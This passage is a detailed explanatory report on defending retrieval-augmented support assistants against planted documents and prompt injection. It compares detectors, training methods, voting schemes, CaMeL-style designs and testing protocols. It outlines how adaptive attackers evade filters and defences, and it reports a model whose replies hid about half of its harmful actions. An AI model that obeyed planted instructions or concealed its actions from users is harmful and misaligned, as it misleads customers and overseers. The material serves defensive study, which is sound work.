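Rai also tested the detectors on 120 pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one context and an attack in the other. The detector judged both halves correctly for 75% of the pairs, compared with 54% for the best ready-made detector. The first version of Prompt Guard scored 9% because it flagged so many harmless instructions, and it also flagged 69% of the safe examples in the main test. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on Yin and colleagues' clean product descriptions. However, product descriptions rarely give instructions and support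 articles constantly do, so the company should measure false alarms on its own documents.

An attacker can download a public detector and rewrite a text until it passes. Neither Rai nor Yin and colleagues tested this. In the LLMail-Inject challenge, participants got feedback after each attempt. On one level that used GPT-4o-mini, most of the teams that tried eventually beat a text classifier.

### Why most alarms can be false

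A detector that looks accurate in a balanced test can still produce mostly false alarms in use. Yin and colleagues' results imply that the fine-tuned detector wrongly flags about 2.8% of clean descriptions. Suppose it checks one million passages, of which 100 come from planted documents. Even if it catches all 100, it will also flag about 28,000 of the 999,900 clean passages, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false.

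If p is the share of passages that are planted, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are false = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + rp)

With f at 2.8% and r at 100%, the result depends heavily on how rare planted passages are:

| Planted passages | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 73% |
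| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.6% |

This effect began to appear when Yin and colleagues ran the fine-tuned detector on the assistant's real search results. With roughly nine clean products for each edited one, about 29% of the alarms were false. They attribute this rate to the imbalance, which explains most of it, but the formula gives only about 20%. The detector may have flagged clean products slightly more often in this test, or there may have been more than nine clean products for each edited one.

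If one passage in 10,000 is planted, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half the alarms to be correct. A tester would need about 30,000 clean passages with no false alarms to support a rate that low, but Rai's test had 342 safe examples.

If the software drops flagged passages, about 13% of questions with five clean passages will lose at least one of them (1 − 0.972⁵), assuming the errors are independent. If staff check the alarms instead, 10,000 questions a day with five clean passages each would produce about 1,400 false alarms a day. At a minute each, checking them would take more than 23 hours.

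Scanning each document once, when it enters the collection, takes much less work. A thousand new tickets a week would produce about 28 false alarms, and once staff approved a harmless ticket, the approval could stand until someone edited it. But no question exists yet at that stage, so a detector like Rai's has to judge the document without one. In Rai's tests, hiding the question lowered the detection rate only from 99.4% to 98.7% but raised the false-positive rate from 2.6% to 3.8%.

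### A plausible false claim from a permitted source

Detectors trained to find instructions can miss almost all false claims. Rai ran the new detector on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, each written to support a false answer, and it flagged two (0.7%). The same model had flagged 14.3% of them before it was trained to find instructions. The training seems to have made it better at recognising instructions but worse at noticing anything else.

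Retrievers have a similar limit. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a passage that names Berlin as the capital of France. It closely matches a question about France's capital, and a retriever that measures similarity will not rank it lower for being false. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can identify such a passage.

A ticket that gives the refund period as ten days could pass every check. It might come from a real customer, contain no hidden text or instructions, and use the same words as a genuine question. Comparing it with other passages could show that they disagree, but not whether the ticket is false or the refund page is out of date. The company can exclude customers' tickets from the sources used to answer refund questions, because customers don't set the policy. That rule wouldn't help if an employee with permission to edit the policy page wrote "ten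 days" there.

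## Limiting what a planted document can make the model do

The ticket that gives the refund period as ten days can pass every check and enter the model's context. The operator can then still change how the model treats it, or limit what the software does with the model's output.

Few defences work against both this ticket and the one that tells the assistant to add a link to an outside website:

| Defence | Ticket with the link | Ticket with the ten-day claim |
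|---|---|---|
| Marking retrieved text as data | The model is less likely to obey | Little or no effect |
| Training the model to rank instructions by source | The model is less likely to obey | Little or no effect |
| Answering from each passage separately | Clean passages can outvote it | Clean passages can outvote it |
| Comparing passages with the model's own knowledge | Depends on the method | Works only if the model knows better |
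| Allowing only approved links | Software removes the link | No effect |

### Telling the model which text is data

A language model receives the operator's directions, the question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text. The simplest defence against planted instructions is to put markers between the trusted and untrusted parts and explain the markers in the prompt. Spotlighting is one version of this. Another method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the retrieved text so that the model still follows it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates as low as 1% for these methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents, when tested with the benchmark's own fixed attacks.

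Markers work only if the model follows them, and *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* warns that a model without suitable training may not. Developers have therefore trained models to make the distinction. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to rank the operator's directions above the user's, and both above text from documents and tools. If a ticket contains an instruction to add a link that conflicts with the operator's directions, the model should leave the link out.

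StruQ marks the boundary between instructions and data with reserved tokens, then trains the model on examples where the data contain an instruction and the correct answer does not follow it. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to the same example and trains the model to prefer the one that does what the user asked over the one that follows the planted instruction.

In a more recent method, *SecOPD* (2026), the model being trained reads an input containing a planted instruction and writes a response. A copy of the original model reads the same input without the planted instruction and scores every token of that response, including the reasoning. Training therefore pushes the model to respond as if the planted instruction were absent.

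These methods need access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a commercial model must rely on the model's developer to apply them. Training can also go too far and make the model ignore every instruction in a document, even when an employee wants it to follow the steps in a repair manual.

The layered framework works without retraining. It screens the user's message, labels each passage by source when the software assembles the context, and checks the answer before delivery. Across GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, the three layers together cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single-layer method in the comparison left it at about 39%. But the framework had a false-positive rate of 4.8%, so a company that receives 10,000 harmless questions a day would wrongly flag about 480 of them.

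### What happened when attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, including Spotlighting, StruQ and a successor to SecAlign. The attacks bypassed most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

In response, some later work makes narrower claims. *RAISED* (2026), another training method, claims robustness only against attacks written without reference to the defended model. Its developers also tested an automated attacker called PISmith, which learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, PISmith never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The developers point out that this failure isn't evidence of robustness, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

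*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of defences against fixed and adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the most successful fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

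The 41.8% rate is much lower than the rates Nasr and colleagues reached, but the gap doesn't show that defences have improved by that much, because the two studies used different models, tasks and attackers. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately gave their attackers a large computing budget.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) shows the effect of that budget on much newer models. The most robust was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with another copy of the same model as the attacker. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker had its full budget. In a separate test on AgentDojo scenarios, an attacker using GLM-5.3 had 25 queries against Gemini Flash 3.6 and its surrounding defences, and succeeded in 6 of 80 cases.

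An attacker who plants support tickets sees only the replies that staff send, so making 150 attempts and learning from each could take months. But an attacker who knows which commercial model the company uses can rent the same model, guess the operator's instructions and test attacks privately. Hiding the assistant's responses therefore slows down only attackers who can't build a reasonable copy of the system.

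Filters that act just before the model reads a document have also been tested against adaptive attacks. *MINE* (2026) removes suspicious stretches of text and keeps the rest of the document. Its developers used full knowledge of the method to design an attack that plants two on-topic pieces of text at opposite ends of a document. With Llama 3.1 70B, the attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one dataset and 23.2% on another. The system answered 85% and 65% of questions correctly under attack, the best accuracy of any defence in the comparison. These results are encouraging, but an outsider trying to break the filter might have designed a stronger attack.

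A survey, *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), finds that reported results for RAG defences rarely carry over from one setting to another. One filter it covers caught every attack in a non-adaptive test, with 1.5% false alarms. In other tests, adaptive attackers with inside knowledge made document detectors miss up to about 96% of planted texts.

### Asking the model to be careful

An operator can also tell the model to question what it reads. This takes almost no effort and could help against false claims, but two papers differ on whether it works.

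*DisarmRAG* reports that commonly used prompts cut the average success rate of existing attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, a caution prompt increased the number of questions on which the system endorsed the false answer, from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

The large drop in *DisarmRAG* comes partly from an unfair comparison. The paper tested three optional lines in the prompt. One asked for a short answer, another told the model to check the context carefully and correct false information, and another told it to use real-world knowledge. These are the average success rates over five attacks and five models on Natural Questions, calculated from the paper's full results:

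| Caution in the prompt | With a request for a short answer | Without that request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 56.0% |
| Use real-world knowledge | 51.0% | 35.1% |
| Check the context | 47.0% | 32.5% |
| Both | 31.1% | 22.9% |

The headline figures compare the top left of this table with the bottom right, so part of the gain attributed to caution came from dropping the request for brevity. A model that must answer in a few words may have less room to notice a problem. The headline's starting figure, 82.3%, is also higher than the table's because it is the average for only the three most successful attacks.

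A fairer comparison stays within one column, so that only the caution lines change. Adding both lines lowered the attack's success rate by 42 percentage points when the prompt asked for a short answer and by 33 when it didn't. The caution lines clearly helped in these tests, but by less than the headline figure of 60 points.

The opposite result in *Prevented is Not Protected* could come from the prompt, the model or the scoring. The model was prompted to be cautious about unreliable evidence. This instruction is vaguer than telling a model to use its own knowledge to correct false information, and it doesn't identify which passage to distrust, so a cautious model might reject the genuine one.

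The models also differed: *Prevented is Not Protected* used Llama 3 8B for this test, while *DisarmRAG* used GPT-4o mini and four larger or more capable models, including DeepSeek R1. With both caution lines and no request for brevity, attacks succeeded 39% of the time on GPT-4o mini, compared with 16% to 21% on the others. A small model may lack the knowledge to correct a false passage, even if it checks carefully.

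Scoring explains less of the disagreement. *Prevented is Not Protected* used a language model to judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim, but searching the same answers for the false claim also showed an increase, from 60 to 72 on HotpotQA and from 64 to 70 on Natural Questions. The increase on Natural Questions could be due to chance. On HotpotQA, both scoring methods show harm, though they differ on how much.

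The same caution prompt could therefore help one assistant and harm another, and neither paper tested the other's prompt on its own models. The support company has another reason to be careful with the line about real-world knowledge. The model's training data probably don't include the company's current refund period. If they do include many shops that allow 14 days, the model might give that figure instead of the one in the genuine policy.

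### One vote per passage

A different approach limits how much any single passage can affect the answer. RobustRAG, proposed by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. In the simplest version, used for multiple-choice questions, each passage that yields an answer counts as one vote.

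The model reads each passage separately, so a planted passage can change only one vote, whether it contains a false claim or an instruction. If the model reads five passages, an attacker would have to plant three of them to control a majority of the votes.

The guarantee also depends on how well the clean passages agree. Suppose the attacker has planted m passages. Among the clean passages, let v₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and v₂ the number for the runner-up. The attacker can't change the result if

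v₁ − v₂ > m

because even m extra votes for the runner-up would leave it behind. Here is how that works for the refund question, with five passages:

| Planted passages | What the clean passages give | Votes after the attack: 30 days to ten | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four give 30 days | 4 to 1 | Yes |
| 1 | Two give 30 days, one outdated page gives ten, one gives no answer | 2 to 2 | No |
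| 2 | All three give 30 days | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| 2 | Two give 30 days, one gives no answer | 2 to 2 | No |
| 3 | Both give 30 days | 2 to 3 | No, the attacker wins |

Two planted passages are harmless only if all three clean passages agree. If the refund rule appears on only one page, one planted passage can be enough to tie the vote. Having the answer on only one page may be common, as it was in the original Natural Questions collection that Zhang and colleagues used. Publishing the rule on several help pages would give the correct answer more votes.

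The guarantee about the model therefore depends on a limit on how many of the retrieved passages the attacker controls. Xiang and colleagues assume this limit, but RobustRAG doesn't enforce it. The company could enforce it by allowing customers' tickets to fill only one of the five places. A cap of one passage per customer would be weaker, since an attacker with three accounts could still supply three tickets.

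### Combining answers written in free text

Simple voting breaks down when answers use different words, since "30 days" and "you have a month" wouldn't count as the same vote. One version of RobustRAG instead extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards the rare keywords, and the model writes a final answer from those that remain, without seeing the passages again. In the tests on short answers, a keyword had to appear in at least

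min(0.2 × n, 3)

answers, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. With ten such passages, the threshold is two. A false keyword that appears only in the answer from one planted passage can't reach the final prompt.

With five passages, the same formula gives a threshold of one, which every keyword meets, so an operator who copied these settings into a five-passage system would lose most of the protection. Raising the multiplier from 0.2 to 0.4 would restore a threshold of two when all five passages produce an answer, but would also discard any correct detail that appears in only one passage.

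To work out what is guaranteed, Xiang and colleagues sort the keywords into those the attacker can't remove, those the attacker can't add, and those that one more mention would bring over the threshold. They run the model on every combination of the borderline keywords and record the worst answer. If there are too many combinations to check, they count the question as unprotected.

Another version combines the model's predictions one token at a time. It adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next token after reading each passage. If no token has a clear enough lead, it uses the token the model would choose without any passages.

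The table shows results for the keyword version with ten passages. The last column assumes that one of the ten is planted. A language model scored each biography out of 100.

| Test | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, Mistral 7B | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| News questions, Llama 2 7B | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, Llama 2 7B | 57% | 56% | 31% |
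| Biographies, Mistral 7B | 78.4 | 64.8 | 46.6 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 7B | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

With RobustRAG, no planted passage of any kind could have made Mistral's answer wrong for 38 of 100 news questions. This guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke offered no such guarantee. But it covers only about half the questions that RobustRAG answers correctly without an attack, and it disappears when five of the ten passages are planted.

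Actual attacks did much less damage than the guarantee allows. When Xiang and colleagues planted an instruction or a false passage, Mistral still answered 72% of the news questions correctly. The attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time with RobustRAG, compared with up to 97% on question answering without it. Accuracy under the worst possible attack is between 38% and 72%.

Short answers lost little accuracy, but biography scores fell by 10 to 14 points because keywords preserve only part of a long text. The token-by-token version did better on biographies, scoring 71.2 with Mistral and 70.6 with Llama, but with Mistral it was 7 points less accurate than ordinary RAG on news questions. Reading passages in groups of three removed that loss but weakened the guarantee, because one planted passage then affects its whole group. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

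Answering from each passage separately also makes it hard to combine facts. Suppose one page lists kettles as electrical goods, and another allows 60 days to return electrical goods. The model needs both pages to work out how long a customer has to return a kettle. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that can be answered from a single passage, and suggest splitting harder questions into parts.

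### Weighing passages that disagree

TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages, then has the model compare the remaining ones with its own knowledge and resolve any conflict. Astute RAG has the model write down its own knowledge before it uses the passages. The model then groups statements that agree, whether they came from the model or from a passage, and answers from the group it rates most reliable.

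*Prevented is Not Protected* tested adapted versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG's keyword method with Llama 3 8B, which read five passages per question. The table shows how many of 100 answers endorsed the false claim:

| Dataset | Planted passages | No defence | Keyword method | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 35 | 34 | 11 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 77 | 58 | 9 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 42 | 20 | 7 |
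| Natural Questions | 5 | 59 | 47 | 2 |

The keyword method made no real difference on HotpotQA with one planted passage. Many HotpotQA questions need facts from two passages, and only 21 of the 100 contexts still contained all the genuine evidence, so the method often had no correct majority to protect.

TrustRAG did well even with five planted passages, which filled the whole context on HotpotQA. Voting can't guarantee anything when every passage is planted, but TrustRAG can fall back on what the model learned in training. This helps with questions about famous people and places, but much less with questions about a company's refund period, which the model has no independent way to check.

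It remains unclear how much this kind of defense reduces the number of useful answers. On questions with no planted passages, the automated judge gave no verdict on whether TrustRAG's answer was correct in 147 of 200 cases from HotpotQA and 139 of 200 from Natural Questions. TrustRAG tends to give long explanations, which may have made its answers hard to grade, or it may often fail to give a definite answer. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy fell from 99% to 82%, which suggests that the loss can be substantial.

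### Limiting the damage after the model complies

If the model does obey the planted ticket, software can still prevent the harm. The earlier formula for the attack success rate then needs another factor:

attack success rate = exposure rate × compliance rate × share of those cases that get past the limits

Suppose the ticket with the outside link reaches the context for 60% of questions, and the model adds the link in 10% of those cases. Without limits, 6% of all replies contain the link. If software removes links to unapproved sites but misses one in 50, the share falls to 0.12%, although the ticket still reaches the context and the model still adds the link just as often.

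The simplest limit is to give the model fewer tools. An assistant that only drafts replies doesn't need to send email, issue refunds or load images from the web. In EchoLeak, data left Copilot through image loading. The drawback of removing tools is that staff must do those jobs themselves.

If the assistant needs a risky tool, the company can require a person to approve each use. The software that carries out the action should generate the approval screen and show the real recipient, amount or file. The model's description isn't reliable enough, since in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies hid about half of its harmful actions. Approval takes time, and people who see hundreds of harmless requests a day may start to approve them without reading, so it makes more sense to reserve approval for actions that are rare or hard to undo.

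### Keeping retrieved text from choosing actions

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, separates the decision about what to do from the reading of untrusted text. Suppose a member of staff asks the assistant to find the refund period and email it to the customer. The work then proceeds in four steps:

1. A planning model reads only the staff member's request and writes a short program: find the policy, extract the refund period, and email it to the address on the customer's account.
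2. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the retrieved passages and returns the refund period.
3. Software records where each piece of information came from as it moves through the program.
4. Before the email goes out, the software checks whether its rules allow that information to go to that recipient.

The planted ticket with the link can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. Even if the ticket completely fools the reading model, that model can return only a value for the refund period. The software can require that value to be a number of days, so it couldn't contain a link.

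The value itself can still be wrong. If the reading model accepts the ten-day claim, the program will email "ten days" to the right customer. A design like CaMeL protects the choice of actions, so the company still needs another defence against false values in those actions.

It also rules out some useful requests. An employee may ask the assistant to read a customer's letter and do whatever the letter requires. The planning model can't write that program in advance because the steps depend on untrusted text. The company can have the assistant propose the steps for approval, or let the letter influence the plan and give up part of the protection. Someone also has to write rules for which information may go where, and rules that are too strict will block ordinary work.

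### Checks in ordinary code

Software can also check the final answer without asking a model to judge it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only set-up that worked used application code to check each response before the user saw it, and no secret leaked in 15,000 attacks. Without such a check, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret under their default safety settings.

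Secrets are unusually easy to check for, because the company knows exactly what must not appear. Links are similar, since software can compare each address with an approved list. Most false claims are harder to check for, because there is no list of everything a customer might wrongly be told.

The refund period is an exception. The company can store it in a database that only the policy team can edit, and have the software hold back any draft that gives a different period. The software would then stop the ten-day claim from reaching customers even if the ticket reached the context and the model repeated its claim. It would also hold back a correct reply about clearance items, which customers must return within ten days, unless the database includes that period too.

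## Checking that a defence works

Suppose the support company installs a filter that removes suspicious tickets before the assistant reads them. A tester could rerun the attacks that previously succeeded and count how many now fail. But the filter also changes what the model reads on questions where the attack already failed or nobody attacked, and some of those answers may get worse. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, October 2026) describes a test that covers all these cases.

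### Four runs of each question

The tester asks every question under four conditions:

| | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| No planted documents | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| Planted documents in the collection | Run 3 | Run 4 |

The tester keeps the question, the attacker's chosen answer, the model version and its settings the same in every run, and records whether the system gave the attacker's answer.

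Runs 3 and 4 show what the defence did under attack. Prevented failures, P, are the share of all questions on which the attack succeeded with the defence off and failed with it on. Introduced failures, J, are the share on which the attack failed with the defence off and succeeded with it on. A filter could introduce a failure by removing the genuine refund page and leaving the planted ticket in place. The net reduction is

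N = P − J

which equals the fall in the attack success rate. Runs 1 and 2 give H, the change in how often the system gives the attacker's answer when nobody has planted anything. A positive H means that the defence made this wrong answer more common on clean questions.

Dahal and Xiong ran this test on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, using planted passages from PoisonedRAG. The main tests used Llama 3 8B with TrustRAG, RobustRAG's keyword method and the caution prompt.

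On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, TrustRAG stopped 20 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 20 others that had failed without it now succeeded, so the total stayed at 60 out of 100. These counts come from string matching, which treats any answer containing the attacker's chosen words as a successful attack.

Some tests can't detect failures that a defence introduces. To save computing time, *InceptionRAG* applies each defence only to attacks that succeeded without it, then reports the share that still succeed. On TrustRAG's HotpotQA results, that method would count 40 of 60 attacks as still working, but miss the 20 that succeeded only with the defence. A reader might conclude that the success rate had fallen from 60% to 40%, when it had stayed at 60%.

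Introduced failures also make the net reduction less certain. For n independent questions, its approximate 95% interval is

N ± 1.96 × √((P + J − N²) / n)

When P and J are both 0.2 and there are 100 questions, the margin is about 12 percentage points. Dahal and Xiong's own interval, which allows for questions that share planted passages, runs from −12 to 13 points. By this scoring, TrustRAG could have made the attack noticeably more or less successful.

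Some changes between runs may have nothing to do with the defence. Suppose a planted ticket works half the time on some questions, whether the defence is on or off. If a tester compares one run with the defence to one without it, the defence will seem to prevent failures on about a quarter of those questions and introduce failures on another quarter. The tester can estimate this effect by repeating run 3 and counting how many answers change.

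### A measure that can rise without better security

Dahal and Xiong also calculate a contrast, Γ. It takes the rise in the attacker's answers that planting causes with the defence off, and subtracts the rise that planting causes with the defence on. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of questions that get the attacker's answer in the four runs, then

Γ = (r₃ − r₁) − (r₄ − r₂) = N + H

The HotpotQA results with one planted passage show how this way of isolating the attack's effect can mislead, even though it seems sensible. The counts are out of 100 questions and again use string matching.

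| Defence | Clean questions: off, on | Attacked questions: off, on | N | H | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 17, 29 | 60, 60 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Keyword method | 17, 7 | 60, 60 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Caution prompt | 17, 4 | 60, 72 | −12 | −13 | −25 |

Planting added 43 cases of the attacker's answer with TrustRAG off and 31 with it on. The same number of attacked questions got that answer either way. The apparent 12-point gain arises only because the answer was more common on clean questions with TrustRAG on.

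The keyword method did as well as the other defence under attack and better on clean questions, yet its Γ is negative. Ranking the two by Γ would therefore put the worse one first. Dahal and Xiong recommend reporting N, H and the success rate under attack alongside Γ, but a tester who reports those three can omit Γ without losing information.

### Mentioning a false answer and endorsing it

TrustRAG's answers are long, with a median of about 170 words on a separate set of clean questions, so they have more chances to mention a wrong alternative, even if only to reject it.

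Dahal and Xiong read the 40 pairs of answers in which TrustRAG had been counted as preventing 20 failures and introducing 20. They confirmed 16 of the prevented failures but only 6 of the introduced ones. In the other 14 cases counted as introduced failures, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence. The net reduction on these pairs was therefore 10 failures, rather than the zero implied by the original counts.

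The model judge, GPT-4o mini, counted only answers that endorsed the claim. That count fell from 35 to 11 with TrustRAG, while the string count stayed at 60. The drop of 24 is larger than the drop of 10 found in the manual review, probably because the review covered only pairs of answers whose string label had changed. If the first answer endorses the claim and the second repeats it to reject it, both contain the same words, so the string label stays the same and the review would have missed the improvement.

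The judge was uncertain about nine answers with the defence off and ten with it on. Even if all ten uncertain answers with the defence on had endorsed the claim, the total would have been 21, well below 35. The caution prompt made things worse by either measure, raising judged endorsements to 61.

The scoring method doesn't always change which defence looks better. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) found different success rates with exact matching and a model judge, but its defence beat ordinary RAG by both measures.

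String matching can also miss successful attacks. A common rule counts an attack as successful only if the false answer appears and the correct one doesn't. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when the first cable was laid under the English Channel. The correct answer was 1850 and the attacker's was 1851. The system replied that both dates were correct, and the rule counted this as a failed attack.

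Wang and colleagues instead sort answers into four groups, according to whether they support only the correct answer, only the false one, both or neither. In one test on Natural Questions, 39% of answers supported only the false answer and 25% were mixed, supporting both, so 64% supported the false answer in total. Accuracy was 55%, because the mixed answers were also counted as correct. A test report should give all four counts so that readers can decide how to treat the mixed answers.

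A model judge also makes mistakes. In *ToxicRAG*, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 285 of 300 answers. It wrongly recorded eight successes and missed seven, so its total of 203 almost matched the annotators' 202. Such errors can cancel out in an overall success rate, but not in counts of prevented and introduced failures, because an error in either run can create a change that never happened. If the judge mislabels 5% of answers independently, about 10% of questions will have at least one wrong label across runs 3 and 4.

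Agreement was a little higher in two other papers. Wang and colleagues' judge matched 293 of 300 manual labels, and a manual review in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) found 98% of 150 judgments correct. In the latter paper, rerunning the judge also reproduced 99.1% of a sample of verdicts, but this measures consistency rather than accuracy, because a judge can repeat the same mistake.

Dahal and Xiong tested their judge on a harder set of answers, deliberately including many disputed ones. The judge gave a definite verdict on endorsement for 69 of the 95 answers, and 64 of those verdicts matched human judgments.

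A tester can run a judge on the whole set and then read every pair whose label changed. Successful attacks from an automated attacker also need a manual check, because the attacker may have learned to fool the judge instead of the assistant. Nasr and colleagues checked all of theirs for this reason.

### One planted passage or five

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that make the system decline to answer if the retriever's similarity scores look unusual. One detector measures gaps between the scores, and they set its threshold so that it would wrongly flag about 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA, it caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that planted one passage per question, but none of the 96 that planted five.

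With five planted passages, the context contained no genuine passages for the planted ones to stand out from. Making the detectors more sensitive barely helped. Even at a false-alarm rate of 20%, none of the six detectors caught more than four of the 96 attacks. On Natural Questions, the gap detector caught 32 of 64 successful attacks with one planted passage, but only one of 92 with five.

TrustRAG showed the opposite pattern. As measured by string matching, it made no net difference to the number of successful attacks with one planted passage on HotpotQA, but it cut that number from 96 to 32 with five. A tester who tried only one of these passage counts could rank either TrustRAG or the detector higher, depending on which count they chose.

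The results come from a small test, since each set of 100 questions forms only ten groups that share planted passages. The researchers ran the full defences mainly with one small, old model. They also adapted TrustRAG and RobustRAG to a common system, so the results don't exactly describe the original versions. The even split between prevented and introduced failures also depended on how the embedding model processed passages. When the researchers changed this, TrustRAG still prevented 21 failures but introduced only 10 or 12.

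An early version of the software saved only the first line of the keyword method's final answers, so the attack appeared to succeed on 23 HotpotQA questions. With the full answers, the count was 60. A tester who sees a sudden large improvement should read some complete answers before believing it.

### Exposure before and after the defence

The four answers don't show which failure a defence reduced. When TrustRAG cut judged endorsements, it may have removed the planted passages, or the model may have read and rejected them. Dahal and Xiong recorded which passages the retriever returned, but don't report how many planted ones remained after TrustRAG's filter.

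In runs 3 and 4, the tester should therefore log whether the retriever returned the planted ticket and whether the model read it. The tester can use the second record to calculate the exposure and compliance rates with and without the defence.

Dahal and Xiong gave every defence the same saved passages, which makes the comparison fair. Reusing them doesn't work for a defence that changes the retriever, because they don't show what the new retriever would return. Such a defence needs a fresh search in runs 2 and 4.

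### Useful answers that the defence loses

A defence that answered "I don't know" to everything would score very well on N and H. In the HotpotQA test, it would prevent all 60 successful attacks, introduce none and remove the attacker's answer from all 17 clean questions that had it. So the tester also needs to count how many of the correct answers from run 1 are still correct in run 2.

Dahal and Xiong tried this on 200 further clean questions from each dataset. The judge marked 92 answers from Natural Questions as correct when no defence was used. The keyword method kept 56 of these and lost 17, and the judge reached no verdict on the other 19. The true loss was therefore between 18% and 39%, if the judge's definite verdicts were right.

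On HotpotQA, TrustRAG kept 20 of 87 correct answers and lost five. The judge gave no verdict on the other 62, so TrustRAG could have lost anywhere from 6% to 77%, a range too wide to be useful. The judge was also less reliable on correctness than on endorsement, and agreed with people on only 50 of 68 definite verdicts.

The support company can avoid much of this trouble by writing down the correct answers in advance. A person can then check in an afternoon whether each of a few hundred replies about refunds says 30 days. The test set should include questions whose answers appear only in old tickets, since a filter on tickets will harm the replies to those questions most.

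### An attacker who knows the defence

A fixed set of attacks shows how a defence performs against people who don't know it exists. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, tested their own defence against an attacker who did know. It screens documents when they enter the collection, ranks the retrieved ones by trust, and has three models vote on the answer. They planted five documents for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions:

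| Attack | Success with no defence | Success with TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Original PoisonedRAG documents | 79% | 1% |
| Same documents with different formatting | 56% | 62% |

The second attacker changed only the formatting of the false passages and used no automated search. The first layer then blocked none of the 500 documents. That layer had provided almost all of the improvement against the original attack, and the other two couldn't make up for its loss.

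Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the defence gives no measurable protection against this attacker and does harm on Natural Questions. That is right for the reformatted attack, but an attacker facing an undefended system would have no reason to reformat anything. The best attack in the table succeeds 79% of the time without the defence and 62% with it, so the defence does give some protection. On HotpotQA, the same comparison gives 89% and 85%, which is hardly any protection. A more determined attacker could also raise both defended rates.

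A tester should report two comparisons. Running the adapted attack with the defence on and then off shows how the defence affects that attack. Comparing the most successful attack on the defended system with the most successful attack on the undefended one shows how much the defence reduces an attacker's best success rate.

Knowing about a defence can help an attacker even when the defence is already weak. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, which looks for signs that a tool's output is steering an agent. Their automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it. On a subset of their scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A company with a small budget can still ask the engineers who built the filter to spend a few days trying to get past it. The US standards agency NIST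 also recommends adapting attacks to new systems and measuring their success over several attempts.

Adding newer attacks is useful even if nobody adapts them to the company's own filter. Wang and colleagues designed one against defences that resolve conflicts between passages, such as Astute RAG. On Natural Questions, averaged over five models, Astute RAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate among exposed questions from 56% to 7%, but cut the newer attack's rate only from 88% to 45%.

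### When to test again

A good result applies only to the embedding model, collection and generator used in the test. If any of them changes, the company should repeat the relevant runs.

A new embedding model changes the ranking and the scores that some detectors rely on. Even with the same embedding model, Dahal and Xiong's gap detector needed a threshold of 0.43 on HotpotQA and about 0.26 on Natural Questions to keep false alarms near 1%. An operator who copied a threshold from one collection to another could miss attacks or block useful answers.

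The collection can also determine how many planted passages a defence tolerates. TriShieldRAG's second layer favours passages that resemble the other retrieved passages. It began to favour planted passages when they made up about 21% of the results on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. Two planted passages out of five (40%) would exceed the limit on the first two collections but not on MS-MARCO.

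Changes to the collection can make a defence look better than it is. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, adding texts with correct answers to HotpotQA cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 81% to 20% with no defence in place. If the company installed a filter in the same month that it rewrote its help pages, a before-and-after comparison would measure the combined effect of both changes. Running all four conditions on the new collection avoids this problem.

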